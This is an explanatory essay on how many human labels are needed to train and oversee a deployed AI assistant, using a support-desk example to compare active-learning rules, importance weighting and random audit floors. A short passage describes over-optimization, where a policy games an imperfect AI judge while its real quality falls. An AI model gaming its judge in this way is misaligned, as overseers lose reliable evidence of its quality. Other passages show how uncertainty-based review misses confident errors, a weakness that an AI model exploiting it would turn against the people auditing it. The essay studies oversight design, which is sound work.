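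Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate with 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), so the distance from a perfect score shrinks as a power of n, as in the cost model. They project that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with the standard one. Together with the measured tenfold saving, this implies that b is about twice as large for the new method. A better training method can therefore reduce the number of labels needed today and also make the required fraction fall faster as volume grows. If the excess failure rate followed A/nᵇ, raising b from ½ to 1 would slow the growth of n* from N^(2/3) to N^(1/2).

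The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold saving is extrapolated from fitted curves, far beyond the 200,000 labels in the experiment. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, which doesn't get tired or misread answers as a person can. The researchers leave to future work conversations with several turns and agents that act over time, which are the episodes a support desk would be labelling.

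A very small set of labels can also be more useful if a model uses it to label more examples. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes training a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 human preferences. The probe then labels the rest of the training set. This worked about as well as training directly on 1,000 to 2,500 human labels. Above that range, training directly on human labels worked better. Performance began to rise after about 100 labels.

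### Whether larger models need fewer labels

Shlegeris suggests in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that a few expensive labels might be best. This depends on larger models learning more from each example, and the experiments don't settle whether they do. In the cost model, a model that learns more from each label has a smaller A.

A smaller A makes expensive labels more attractive. Suppose $50 labels miss some faults, and at least 1% of episodes still have a fault however many of these labels are used for training. With $500 labels, that minimum is 0.2%. The table gives the cheapest result for a hundred million episodes if each failure costs $2. All of these inputs are invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments that compare using more labels with using better ones.

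| A | Price of a label | Labels | Cost of labels and excess failures | Cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | 20,000 | $2.0m | $2.0m | $4.0m |
| 100 | $500 | 6,300 | $6.3m | $0.4m | $6.7m |
| 1 | $50 | 2,000 | $0.2m | $2.0m | $2.2m |
| 1 | $500 | 630 | $0.6m | $0.4m | $1.0m |

The cheap label is the better choice when A is 100, and the $500 label is better when A falls below about 14. Higher volume also favors the $500 label, because the cost of missed faults grows in proportion to N, while the cost of labels and excess failures grows only as √N. Even with A at 100, the $500 label is better above roughly 730 million episodes.

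A probably falls as models grow, because a large model has already learned from its original training text what a polite reply or a correct refund looks like. The labels are then needed only to train it to use the right abilities, which takes fewer examples than teaching those abilities. The success of a probe trained on 500 preferences fits this explanation, since the probe could only read what the model already represented. A reader of Shlegeris's post also pointed to a reinforcement learning study in which larger models learned from fewer samples, though it involved several agents learning together, which differs from correcting one deployed assistant.

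But the probe's advantage was about the same at every model size in that study, so the study is no evidence that each label helps more as models grow. Asghari and colleagues trained only one size of policy. The argument from existing abilities is weaker when a company wants a model to do something better than any person whose writing it learned from, because labels then have to help build a new ability, which could take far more of them. Companies also give larger models harder work, so A may not fall in practice even if it would fall on a fixed task.

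Training on a small set of expensive labels also has practical drawbacks. Ten wrong labels out of 630 are 1.6% of the training data. Shlegeris compares future overseers to researchers who write *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safety training. The researchers can write them, but each one takes so long that they can't change the model and quickly check a lot of its new behaviour. The support desk would have the same trouble checking a new policy. With A at 1, training on 630 labels would leave an excess failure rate of about 0.16%. By the rule of three, confirming a failure rate that low would take about 1,900 labels with no failures among them, three times as many as the desk used for training.

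## Choosing episodes to label as they arrive

A model learns most from a label it could not have predicted. If the support desk's AI judge already predicts correctly that staff will pass a polite answer about opening hours, paying $8 to confirm it barely changes the judge. *Active learning* means choosing the cases that teach a model more per label. Most of its theory concerns *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into a few categories. At the desk, the classifier is the judge, which predicts whether staff would mark a conversation good or bad. Its scores then train the policy.

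### Streams and pools

In *stream-based* selection, the desk sees each episode once and must either send it to a reviewer or let it go. In *pool-based* selection, the desk stores unlabelled episodes and chooses among them later. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pool-based loop, in which engineers train a model on a few labels, use it to pick the most informative stored cases, have people label them, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

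Suppose staff approve refund claims below some amount and reject those above it, and the judge has to learn the cutoff from 10,000 claims. With a pool, the desk can sort the claims by size, label the middle one, discard the half that the label settles, and repeat. About 14 labels find the cutoff. In a stream, the desk has to take claims as they arrive, so it labels only those that fall between the largest approved claim and the smallest rejected one. After t claims, the next one has about a 2/t chance of falling in that gap, so the desk labels roughly 2 × ln(10,000), or 18, in total. Random labelling would need nearly all 10,000 labels to locate the cutoff as precisely.

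Stream selection does only slightly worse here, and *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (2014) likewise describes it as the slightly weaker setting. A pool also makes all the unlabelled cases available from the start, so their features can help set each one's chance of being labelled. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) uses this advantage.

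Episodes can be stored and selected later if the log holds everything a reviewer needs: the messages, the assistant's actions, and the account and rules as they stood that day. A support desk that retrains weekly can store each day's conversations and choose among them at midnight, with little added delay. Choosing episodes as they arrive is still necessary when the company must delete conversations quickly for privacy, when an agent's files are too large to keep, or when a person must approve an action before it happens.

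### Labelling close calls

A *linear* classifier multiplies each feature of a conversation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive it predicts "good", and if negative, "bad". The total's distance from zero is the *margin*, a rough measure of confidence. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, give this rule for each new case:

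1. Compute the total m and predict its sign.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability b/(b + |m|), where b is a positive constant set in advance.
3. On heads, get the label. If the prediction was wrong, move the weights towards the right answer. Otherwise, change nothing.

With b = 0.25, the desk labels every conversation with a margin of 0, half of those with a margin of 0.25, and 5% of those with a margin of 4.75.

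Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that, with the right b, the expected number of mistakes, including those on unlabelled cases, has the same upper bound as for a classifier that sees every label. In the proof, each labelled mistake adds b + |m| to a total. The amount grows with |m| because correcting a more confident mistake makes more progress, and the total can't exceed a limit set by the difficulty of the problem. A mistake is labelled with probability b/(b + |m|), so it adds exactly b on average, whatever its margin. Dividing the limit by b therefore bounds the expected number of mistakes.

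The result holds for cases in any order, as long as each case is fixed before the coin lands. But choosing b well requires knowing something about the data beforehand. If a perfect linear classifier exists and no input vector is longer than 1, the best b is 0.5, and using 0.05 instead triples the limit on mistakes.

In practice, b sets the share of cases that people label. On 40,000 Reuters news stories, people labelled 29% at b = 0.25, 60% at b = 1 and 72% at b = 1.75. At every rate tested, the rule beat labelling the same share at random, though by less as the rate rose. These settings don't carry over to other classifiers, and a more elaborate version of the same algorithm needed b = 0.04 to reach 29%.

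Margins are also less useful when inputs have very many features. *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) finds that choosing cases by margin can then be less efficient than choosing them at random.

### Labelling where models disagree

The stream rule in the refund example uses *disagreement-based sampling*. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published the basic version in 1994, and lecture notes from the University of Washington describe it. The learner keeps every candidate model that fits the labels so far. When a new case arrives, the learner requests a label only if the remaining candidates disagree about it, then drops the candidates that were wrong. If they all agree, their shared answer is correct, provided that one of the candidates is right.

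A single wrong label can ruin this method. If the true cutoff for refunds is $200 and a reviewer mistakenly rejects a $150 claim, the learner drops every cutoff above $150, including the correct one. It then rejects every claim between $150 and $200 without requesting another label. Because the learner only requests labels where candidates disagree, every wrong verdict removes the correct cutoff. If reviewers make mistakes on 5% of claims, the chance of at least one mistake among 18 labels is 60%.

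### Weighting each label by 1/p

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, designed a method that can recover from wrong labels. For each case, the learner does the following:

1. It sets a query probability p from the case and the labels collected so far.
2. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p. On heads, a person labels the case, and the learner stores the label with a weight of 1/p.
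3. It chooses the model with the smallest weighted loss over all the stored labels.

The learner keeps every candidate whose weighted record is within a certain margin of the best so far, and this margin shrinks as cases accumulate. It then sets p to the largest possible difference between any two remaining candidates' losses on the new case, on a scale from 0 to 1. One wrong label makes the right candidate's record slightly worse but rarely eliminates that candidate.

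Suppose three conversations arrive with p = 0.9, 0.25 and 0.05. The table shows what happens if the desk sees 1,000 conversations like each of them.

| Conversation | p | Weight | Labels expected from 1,000 | Weighted total | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund dispute under a new rule | 0.9 | 1.1 | 900 | 1,000 | 11 |
| A missing parcel marked as delivered | 0.25 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 55 |
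| A question about opening hours | 0.05 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 138 |

After weighting, each kind of conversation counts for 1,000 on average, its true share of the traffic, so the sample is unbiased even though the desk labelled 18 times as many refund disputes as questions about opening hours. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that this correction depends on knowing p. The weighting would not work if the desk labelled only the 3,000 conversations with the lowest margins, because p would be 0 for all the others.

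The weights also keep the policy's incentives even across episodes. A bad reply about opening hours is 18 times less likely to reach a reviewer than one in a refund dispute, but it counts 18 times as much if reviewed.

Small values of p make training unstable. A single label on opening hours can move the model as far as 18 labels on refund disputes, so one reviewer's mistake on an easy question can undo the effect of many careful labels. For an episode with a loss of 1, the variance of its weighted contribution is (1 − p)/p, which is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 3 at 0.25, 19 at 0.05 and 999 at 0.001. Chance also determines whether one of these heavily weighted labels arrives in a given week, so two training runs with the same settings can produce noticeably different models.

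Beygelzimer and colleagues set p in a way that limits the effect of large weights. Their p is at least as large as the difference in loss between any two remaining candidates, so that difference multiplied by the weight, 1/p, is never more than 1. Large weights therefore occur only on cases where the candidates differ little in loss. Setting p from a language model's uncertainty score doesn't ensure this, because the score may be low on a case where the candidates differ a great deal. For any way of setting p other than their own, their guarantee requires a minimum value of p, and the possible error in the estimated loss grows in proportion to 1 divided by that minimum. In one of their experiments, they used ten decision trees as the candidates and kept p at 0.1 or above, so no label had a weight above 10.

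Because the desk recorded each p, it could later use the same labels to estimate how a different judge or selection rule would have performed.

### How many labels theory saves

When some candidate classifies every case correctly, selection can save an enormous number of labels. To reach an error rate ε, a learner with random labels needs a number that grows as 1/ε. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) shows that disagreement-based sampling needs about

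θ × d × log(1/ε)

labels, ignoring smaller factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which is larger for more flexible sets of candidates. The *disagreement coefficient* θ measures how quickly the candidates' disagreements shrink as they get better. If all the remaining candidates differ from the best one on at most a share r of cases, then the share on which any of them disagree with it is at most θr. For a single cutoff, θ is 2. The table uses θ = 2 and d = 10.

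| Target error rate | Random labels, d/ε | Disagreement-based labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 138 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 184 |

Classifiers with many features gain less. *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, gives θ as at most π times the square root of the number of features for a linear classifier on evenly spread data. With 1,000 features, this limit is about 99. At a target error of 1%, the formula then gives roughly 460,000 labels, more than the 100,000 for random labelling. At 0.01%, it gives about 900,000, while random labelling needs 10 million.

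When labels are noisy, the number needed can grow much faster than logarithmically as ε shrinks. The best candidate's error rate, η, includes the reviewers' own mistakes. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, getting within ε of that rate takes at least about dη²/ε² labels, even when episodes are selected. Random labelling takes about dη/ε². Halving ε therefore requires four times as many labels under either method, and selection can reduce the total by a factor of at most 1/η. The largest possible saving is about twentyfold if reviewers mislabel 5% of episodes, and between five- and sixfold if they mislabel 18%, as the GDPval experts may have done.

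Those are limits on what any method could achieve, and the guaranteed saving is smaller. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) bounds the number of labels by 4θη times the number of cases, plus smaller terms. With θ = 2 and η = 5%, the learner may need labels on 40% of the cases. If η is 12.5%, it may need labels on all of them.

These results are also of little use for neural networks, which can fit so many patterns that d may be infinite. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) instead counts the cases close to the boundary between two answers. A support desk might estimate that number from its own traffic, but questions about unclear rules could make it large.

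### Asking an expert or guessing

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies a system similar to the support desk. Customers' questions arrive one at a time, each as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, the system either calls an expert, who gives the right answer at a cost, or guesses and gets no feedback on whether it was right. Réveillard and colleagues count every wrong guess and every call along the way, whereas much research on pools counts only the errors of the finished classifier.

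In the researchers' experiments, a correct guess earns 1 point, a call loses 1 and a wrong guess loses 10. Guessing therefore scores better than calling, on average, only if the guess has more than a 9 in 11 chance (about 82%) of being right. The researchers measure regret as the points lost relative to a system that always knows the answer.

Their cautious method, the *hull rule*, assumes that the questions with a given answer form a region without dents in the space of embeddings. For each answer, the system keeps the questions that experts have labelled with it and finds their *convex hull*, the smallest dent-free shape that contains them. On a flat map, that is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. If a new question falls inside a hull, the system gives that hull's answer. Otherwise it calls an expert and adds the question to the matching hull. A region without dents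 contains everything between its points, so under this assumption the system never gives a wrong answer.

Regret then comes only from calls. Réveillard and colleagues prove that in an embedding space with d dimensions, regret over T questions grows no faster than (log T)^d. In one dimension, regret is at most 2N log(T + 1) times the points lost per call, where N is the number of possible answers. No method can improve on this one-dimensional bound by more than a constant factor.

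In d dimensions, a hull needs more than d points to have any volume, and random points cover a negligible part of a region until their number is exponential in d. Until then, almost every question falls outside the hulls and goes to an expert. The guarantee is therefore informative only when T exceeds something like e^d. A year of the desk's traffic, 365 million conversations, is about e²⁰, enough for roughly 20 dimensions. The embeddings that Réveillard and colleagues tested have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. For 784 dimensions, e^d is a 341-digit number, far more questions than any support desk will ever receive.

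For shorter periods, they propose calling the expert on every question until the system knows the centre of each answer's cluster, then guessing the answer whose centre is nearest. The regret is proportional to N log N, but only if the clusters lie far apart and are about equally common. On real questions from Quora, which they sorted into 1,103 groups, this method didn't learn effectively because each group contained only a few questions.

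The version that worked best relaxes the hull rule with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. The system guesses if the distance to the nearest hull is at most τ times the distance to the next nearest. For example, if τ is 0.8 and the second hull is 0.5 away, the system guesses when the nearest hull is at most 0.4 away and otherwise calls an expert. Setting τ to 0 gives the original rule. If τ is 1, the system never calls an expert once every answer has an example.

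This version had the lowest regret of the four methods in the Quora test, and the best thresholds were high. But the researchers chose each threshold by comparing results on the same data, which a company can't do before deployment, and they haven't proved that its regret stays low. All their guarantees also assume that questions keep coming from the same mix. If someone could choose each question to fall near the boundary between two answers, any method would make mistakes or call the expert at a constant rate.

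### Where an uncertainty score comes from

Embeddings of support conversations mostly reflect their topic, so a correct refund and an incorrect one may have nearly identical embeddings. The desk therefore also needs a score for how unsure the judge is about the reply, which it can get in several ways.

| Source of the score | How the desk computes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's probabilities | One grade, read as a probability for each verdict | The probabilities may be badly calibrated |
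| Repeated grades | Five grades of the same conversation, scored by how much they differ | Doubt that comes from the judge's wording looks like doubt about the reply |
| Several judges | Judges trained on different samples of the labels, scored by how much they differ | Judges built on the same model share mistakes |
| Embeddings | Distance from the nearest labelled conversation | Finds unfamiliar topics, even if the replies are fine |

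Xia and colleagues list three ways to turn probabilities into a score. *Least confidence* uses the probability of the most likely verdict, *margin sampling* uses the gap between the top two probabilities, and *maximum entropy* uses the spread over all of them. If the only possible verdicts are "good" and "bad", all three methods rank conversations in the same order. They can differ if "can't tell" is also a possible verdict. Suppose the judge gives one conversation probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another 40%, 30% and 30%. Margin sampling picks the first because its top two probabilities are almost tied, while the other two methods pick the second.

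Repeated grading follows a method that Xia and colleagues describe, in which a language model answers the same question several times and the variation among its answers measures its uncertainty. At one cent a grade, grading a million conversations five times each would cost $50,000 a day, more than twice what the desk spends on labels. The desk could instead grade a random 100,000 five times each for $5,000, the price of about 600 labels. A conversation's overall p would then be one tenth of its chance of going to a reviewer once graded.

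The desk should test a score before relying on it. Suppose it has labelled 1,000 random conversations and the judge was wrong about 50 of them. If the score is useless, each tenth of the sample, ranked by score, should contain about five of these errors. If the highest-scoring tenth contains 20, the score helps identify the judge's doubtful cases. Even a good score will miss errors that the judge makes confidently and consistently.

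### Keeping to a daily budget

After paying for grades, the desk can label about 2,400 conversations a day. It can set the chance of sending a graded conversation to a reviewer at λs, where s is its uncertainty score from 0 to 1. If the average score is 0.2, the scores of the 100,000 graded conversations add up to 20,000, so λ must be 2,400/20,000, or 0.12. The most doubtful conversations (s = 1) then have an overall p of 1.2% and a weight of 83. If the desk treats every score below 0.05 as 0.05, the smallest p is 0.06%, and no label weighs more than 20 times as much as another. Only the ratio between weights matters for stability, so a desk that labels very few conversations can still avoid the instability that a tiny p causes.

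Traffic varies, so a fixed λ won't keep the desk within budget. On a day with twice as many conversations, still grading a tenth of them would double both the grading bill and the number of labels requested. The desk can forecast each hour's volume and scores from the same hour a week before, set the grading share and λ before the hour starts, and record each conversation's p. The coin flips also make the number of labels vary, typically by about 50 a day.

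If 2,700 conversations still reach the queue and staff have time for 2,400, the desk should drop 300 at random from the whole day's queue and multiply every p by 2,400/2,700. The worst response is to close the queue when the day's quota is full, because people who write in the evening may have different problems and would never get reviewed. With a stored pool, the desk doesn't need a forecast because it knows the day's volume and scores before it draws.

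A simpler method works if the desk only wants a fixed number of random episodes from a stream of unknown length. The desk keeps the first n episodes. After that, it keeps the t-th episode with probability n/t and, if it does, discards one of the n it already held, chosen at random. At the end of the day, every episode has the same chance of being in the sample, and the desk has never stored more than n at once.

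### Avoiding near-duplicates

Most theory assumes that the model learns from each label before it chooses the next case. But the desk labels thousands of conversations between retrainings, so the judge can be unsure about the same thing hundreds of times. Suppose a courier's website fails and 20,000 customers send almost the same message. If the judge gives each one the maximum score, the desk will label about 240 of them, a tenth of its daily budget, though the first few would have been enough.

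The desk can group conversations with similar embeddings and label at most, say, 20 from each group. If staff draw 20 at random from a group of 20,000, each conversation has a labelling probability p of 0.1%, and the weighted total still represents the whole group. Drawing only one from each group would be a mistake, since two customers who use the same words may have different rights to a refund.

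Xia and colleagues describe more elaborate methods. *Coreset* selection picks cases that are spread out across the embedding space, and methods such as BADGE combine spread with uncertainty. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes two main ways to save labels, which are using the natural clusters in unlabelled data and narrowing down the candidate models. If 20 random members of a cluster all get the same verdict, the rest probably deserve it too, though by the rule of three up to about 15% of them could still be different.

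### Reviewing more where failures have been found

An organisation can also raise p for kinds of task that have recently gone wrong. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, built a simulated overseer that works this way. It watches only a fraction of an agent's episodes and prefers the types of task it trusts less. They use it to measure how much supervision the agent needs, with the formula

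B = (W + 2I)/N,

where W is the number of episodes the overseer watched, I is the number in which it stepped in, and N is the total. If it watches 300 of 1,000 episodes and steps in 30 times, B is 0.36.

A failure that the overseer doesn't watch doesn't count towards B. An agent that fails mainly on trusted tasks would therefore seem to need little supervision. Zavattari and colleagues also report failure counts from watching every episode, which is possible in a small simulation but not at a support desk. They don't test whether preferring distrusted tasks finds more failures than sampling at random.

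The desk should base such a rule on failure rates. If staff review 1,000 billing conversations and find 30 bad ones, and review 300 about deliveries and find nine, both rates are 3%. A rule based on counts would send more reviewers to billing, where they would find more failures. Rates from small samples can also mislead. One failure in 20 labels suggests a rate of 5%, but a task type that fails 2% of the time will produce at least one failure in 20 about a third of the time. The desk could double a type's review rate after a failure, then gradually return it to normal over the next few weeks if no more appear, keeping every type at or above a fixed minimum.

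## What selective labelling has saved and what it misses

In some tests on language models, selection rules needed a third or even five sixths fewer labels than random choice, and in others they saved none. A rule that selects the episodes a model is least certain about also misses the mistakes that the model makes with confidence. The support desk therefore has to estimate how many labels selection will save and decide how many to use on episodes drawn purely at random.

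### Tests in which selection saved labels

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used two sets of real human choices between pairs of summaries, one for Reddit posts and one for news articles. They hid the choices, used a rule to select which ones to reveal, and trained a model on the revealed choices to predict people's preferences.

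A model can be unsure because two summaries are so evenly matched that people themselves split, and then a label teaches it little. It can also be unsure because it hasn't yet learned something that people agree on. To separate these cases, the rule trains several copies of the model and computes

U = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H, the *entropy*, is 1 for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. If ten copies all give a summary a 50% chance of winning, both terms are 1 and U is 0. If five copies are sure it will win and five are sure it will lose, the average prediction is still 50%, but each copy's entropy is 0. U is then 1, and a label would show which five are wrong.

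Gleave and Irving had already tried this measure and found no benefit over random choice. Melo and colleagues attributed this to the near-duplicates that such a rule picks when people label in large batches, so they added a term that favours requests unlike those already chosen. The model then needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice on the Reddit posts and 68% fewer on the news articles. These savings are for predicting people's choices, and a policy trained on the predictions might gain more or less.

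*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of selective labelling on the policy itself. It used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The selection rule combined a score for how varied the policy's answers to a request were with a score for how confidently the policy ranked a pair. A label that contradicts a confident ranking corrects a larger error. With an AI model as the labeller and policies of about a billion parameters, selection raised the win rate by 1% to 6% on average.

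*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a much larger saving. For each request, 30 models from 12 families wrote an answer. A group of small networks predicted the quality of each answer and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction. A rule then picked two answers, and a large language model decided which was better. On the data from each rule, the researchers trained a reward model and the same eight-billion-parameter model, called the policy. They tested the policy on maths, following instructions, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The table shows how far each score rose above its starting point, which was 0.506 for the policy and 0.290 for the reward model.

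| How the rule picks two answers | Answers labelled per request | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that each look best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One that looks best and one that looks worst | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The largest gap in quality that seems plausible | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
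| A large model's answer and a tiny model's answer | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a worse policy than random choice did, and a reward model about as good. Selection rules aimed at pairs with a wide gap in quality did far better. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of those pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full dataset, a saving of only a third.

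The researchers argue that a choice between two strong answers is noisy, while a strong answer paired with a weak one gives a clear training signal. The method in the last row of the table supports this. It uses no labels and treats a 32-billion-parameter model's answers as better than those of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. It gave the best policy under DPO, but it did much worse with two other training methods, and its reward model was far below the random one. Much of the benefit for the policy therefore came from contrast between answers rather than from knowing where a model was unsure.

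Asghari and colleagues, whose method matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, selected by uncertainty. Their policy wrote sixteen answers to each request, and 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The method chose the pair on which the networks disagreed most for labelling. One request asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". The tenfold saving also includes the effect of continuous training. The researchers credit both continuous training and the selection rule with large gains, and report that earlier work on choosing informative comparisons found savings of two to five times.

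The largest figure, a reduction in training data of up to 10,000 times, comes from work on ad safety by Google Research (2025). The blogger joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describes the steps:

1. A language model labels a large pool of cases with few or no examples to guide it.
2. A clustering program finds regions where cases the model called positive overlap with cases it called negative.
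3. Experts label only cases from those regions.
4. Engineers train the model on the experts' labels and repeat the process, tracking how far the model and the experts agree beyond chance.

This loop changes both the choice of cases and the quality of the labels, so the saving doesn't measure selection alone. The loop also has no step for sending experts a cluster in which the model gives every case the same wrong label.

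### Tests in which random choice did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh et al., 2026) repeated the 2024 test of active preference learning with newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. It compared selection with random choice at the same number of labels, using several AI judges, from a weak one to GPT-5. Selection did not consistently improve the win rate, and it made each cycle of choosing, labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. The researchers think that modern models need only a little steering, and that a policy's current answers are varied enough for random ones to teach almost as much as selected ones.

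Selection did help in one fragile case. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, using a judge built for safety. Choosing examples at random lowered the model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, though the drop varied enormously between runs because some collapsed. With selection, accuracy hardly changed. The gap between random choice and selection was far smaller for the stronger models. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and their results may not hold for models ten or more times larger.

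Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to improve an AI judge by giving it an expert's written feedback. A stronger model played the expert. From a pool of about 100 samples, they chose the ones for the judge to learn from in three ways:

- at random
- by highest variance, taking the samples whose grades varied most, relative to their average, when the judge graded each one ten times
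- by largest disagreement, taking the samples on which the judge and the expert differed most about how an answer compared with others to the same request.

None of the three selection methods produced a judge that agreed better with the expert, either at the start or after training had changed the policy. The results of two prompts written from the same samples differed more than the selection methods' average results did. Choosing by disagreement can't save labels, because the expert has to grade the whole pool first. Its failure is still informative, because even choosing examples using direct evidence of the judge's mistakes didn't help. But the judge's prompt could hold only five to ten full examples, so the result may not carry over to training on thousands.

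*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) reports that selection helped only within a narrow range of budgets. Mallen and Belrose trained a model on cheap, error-prone labels, then on accurate ones that cost ten times as much. In one version, the accurate labels went to the examples the model was least sure of after training on the cheap ones. With a budget equal to the cost of 257 accurate labels, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. At budgets of 17, 65, 1,025 and 4,097, accuracy was the same with and without selection.

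At the two smallest budgets, the best plan bought no accurate labels, so there was nothing to select. At the largest, it bought only accurate labels, so there was no earlier training on cheap labels to identify the hard cases. Mallen and Belrose also point out that accurate labelling has to wait until the training on cheap labels finishes, which adds latency.

Osman and Merrett (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model's internal activity could identify the most useful examples to put in its prompt. The rank correlation between their measures and an example's usefulness never exceeded 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and they advise against using such measures.

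### Why the savings differ

The saving depends first on how much the candidates vary. Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 models, some far better than others, while Oh and colleagues chose among answers from a single policy. The support desk's conversations also come from one policy, so it should expect results closer to those of Oh and colleagues. To get wider gaps in quality, it would have to generate alternative replies and ask staff to compare them.

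Melikidze et al. and Asghari et al. obtained one comparison for every request and chose only which two answers to compare. The desk instead has to choose which conversations to label, which is closer to the problem Mallen and Belrose studied.

Noise in human labels also limits the saving. Melo and colleagues report that people typically agree on 60% to 75% of such comparisons. If there is one right answer and people err independently, each person is wrong 15% to 28% of the time. At those error rates, selection could reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about four to seven in the worst case that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed. The savings of 33% and 68% are factors of 1.5 and 3, both below that limit. The larger savings came from tests with AI labellers, or from methods that also changed something else.

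Finally, the choice of metric matters. When Oh and colleagues trained against their weakest judge, some policies reached win rates above 90% while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. This is *over-optimization*, in which a policy learns to score well with an imperfect judge while its real quality drops. Win rate alone would have made the training look successful.

The desk can run its own comparison by training one copy of the judge on a week's selected labels and another on the same number of labels from randomly chosen conversations. It can then test both copies on 3,000 newly labelled random conversations. If the two copies disagree on 5% of these, the test measures the difference in their accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points.

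### Mistakes made with confidence

If an assistant has learned the wrong goal from too many conversations about late parcels, it will confidently offer a refund to a customer who asks for a repair. An AI judge that learned from the same conversations will confidently score that reply as good. Because both models are confident, a rule that selects uncertain cases for labelling will miss the error, and the assistant will keep refusing repairs however many uncertain cases are labelled.

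Measurements of models' uncertainty show that models are often wrong without seeming unsure. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) had a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answer 456 questions without a definition it needed. It tested three warning signs: disagreement among ten answers to the same question, the spread of votes among the options, and the model's stated confidence. Each sign was scored by its *AUROC*, the chance that a random wrong answer looks more doubtful than a random right one. All three scored about 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. The same problem arises at a support desk when the returns policy changes and the assistant, which hasn't seen the new rule, gives the old answer every time.

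A doubt score with an AUROC of 0.62 is a weak guide to which of a judge's verdicts are wrong. If the judge makes 50 errors in 1,000 conversations, and its doubt scores for right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, the most doubtful tenth will contain about 10 of the errors. A random tenth would contain about 5. The other 40 or so errors are in conversations that the rule seldom picks.

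A model's wording is even less useful for finding its errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

A different model can catch some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model's repeated answers agreed closely, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. The desk could therefore add a judge model from another company, one never trained on the desk's labels. This won't catch mistakes that both models make, such as breaking a returns rule that neither has seen.

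Selective labelling can also help measure a model's error rate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) estimated error rates by labelling cases that a second, often smaller, model had chosen. This was usually more accurate than random testing, but it did badly in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter model chose the examples for testing a model of the same size and set-up. Shared blind spots may be the reason, though the paper doesn't establish that.

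### The random floor

The remedy that doesn't depend on any model's judgement is a *random floor*, a part of the budget reserved for episodes drawn at random. Suppose a system runs a million episodes in a round and the company can label 10,000. The 20,000 episodes the judge is least sure of contain 5,000 failures, and the other 980,000 contain 1,000 confident failures.

The company first draws its random episodes from all the traffic, then draws the rest at random from the 20,000 doubtful episodes. The table shows what staff would find on average.

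| Random labels | Targeted labels | Doubtful failures found | Confident failures found | Chance of finding no confident failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,765 | 3 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,010 | 2 | 14% |
| 500 | 9,500 | about 2,380 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 100% |

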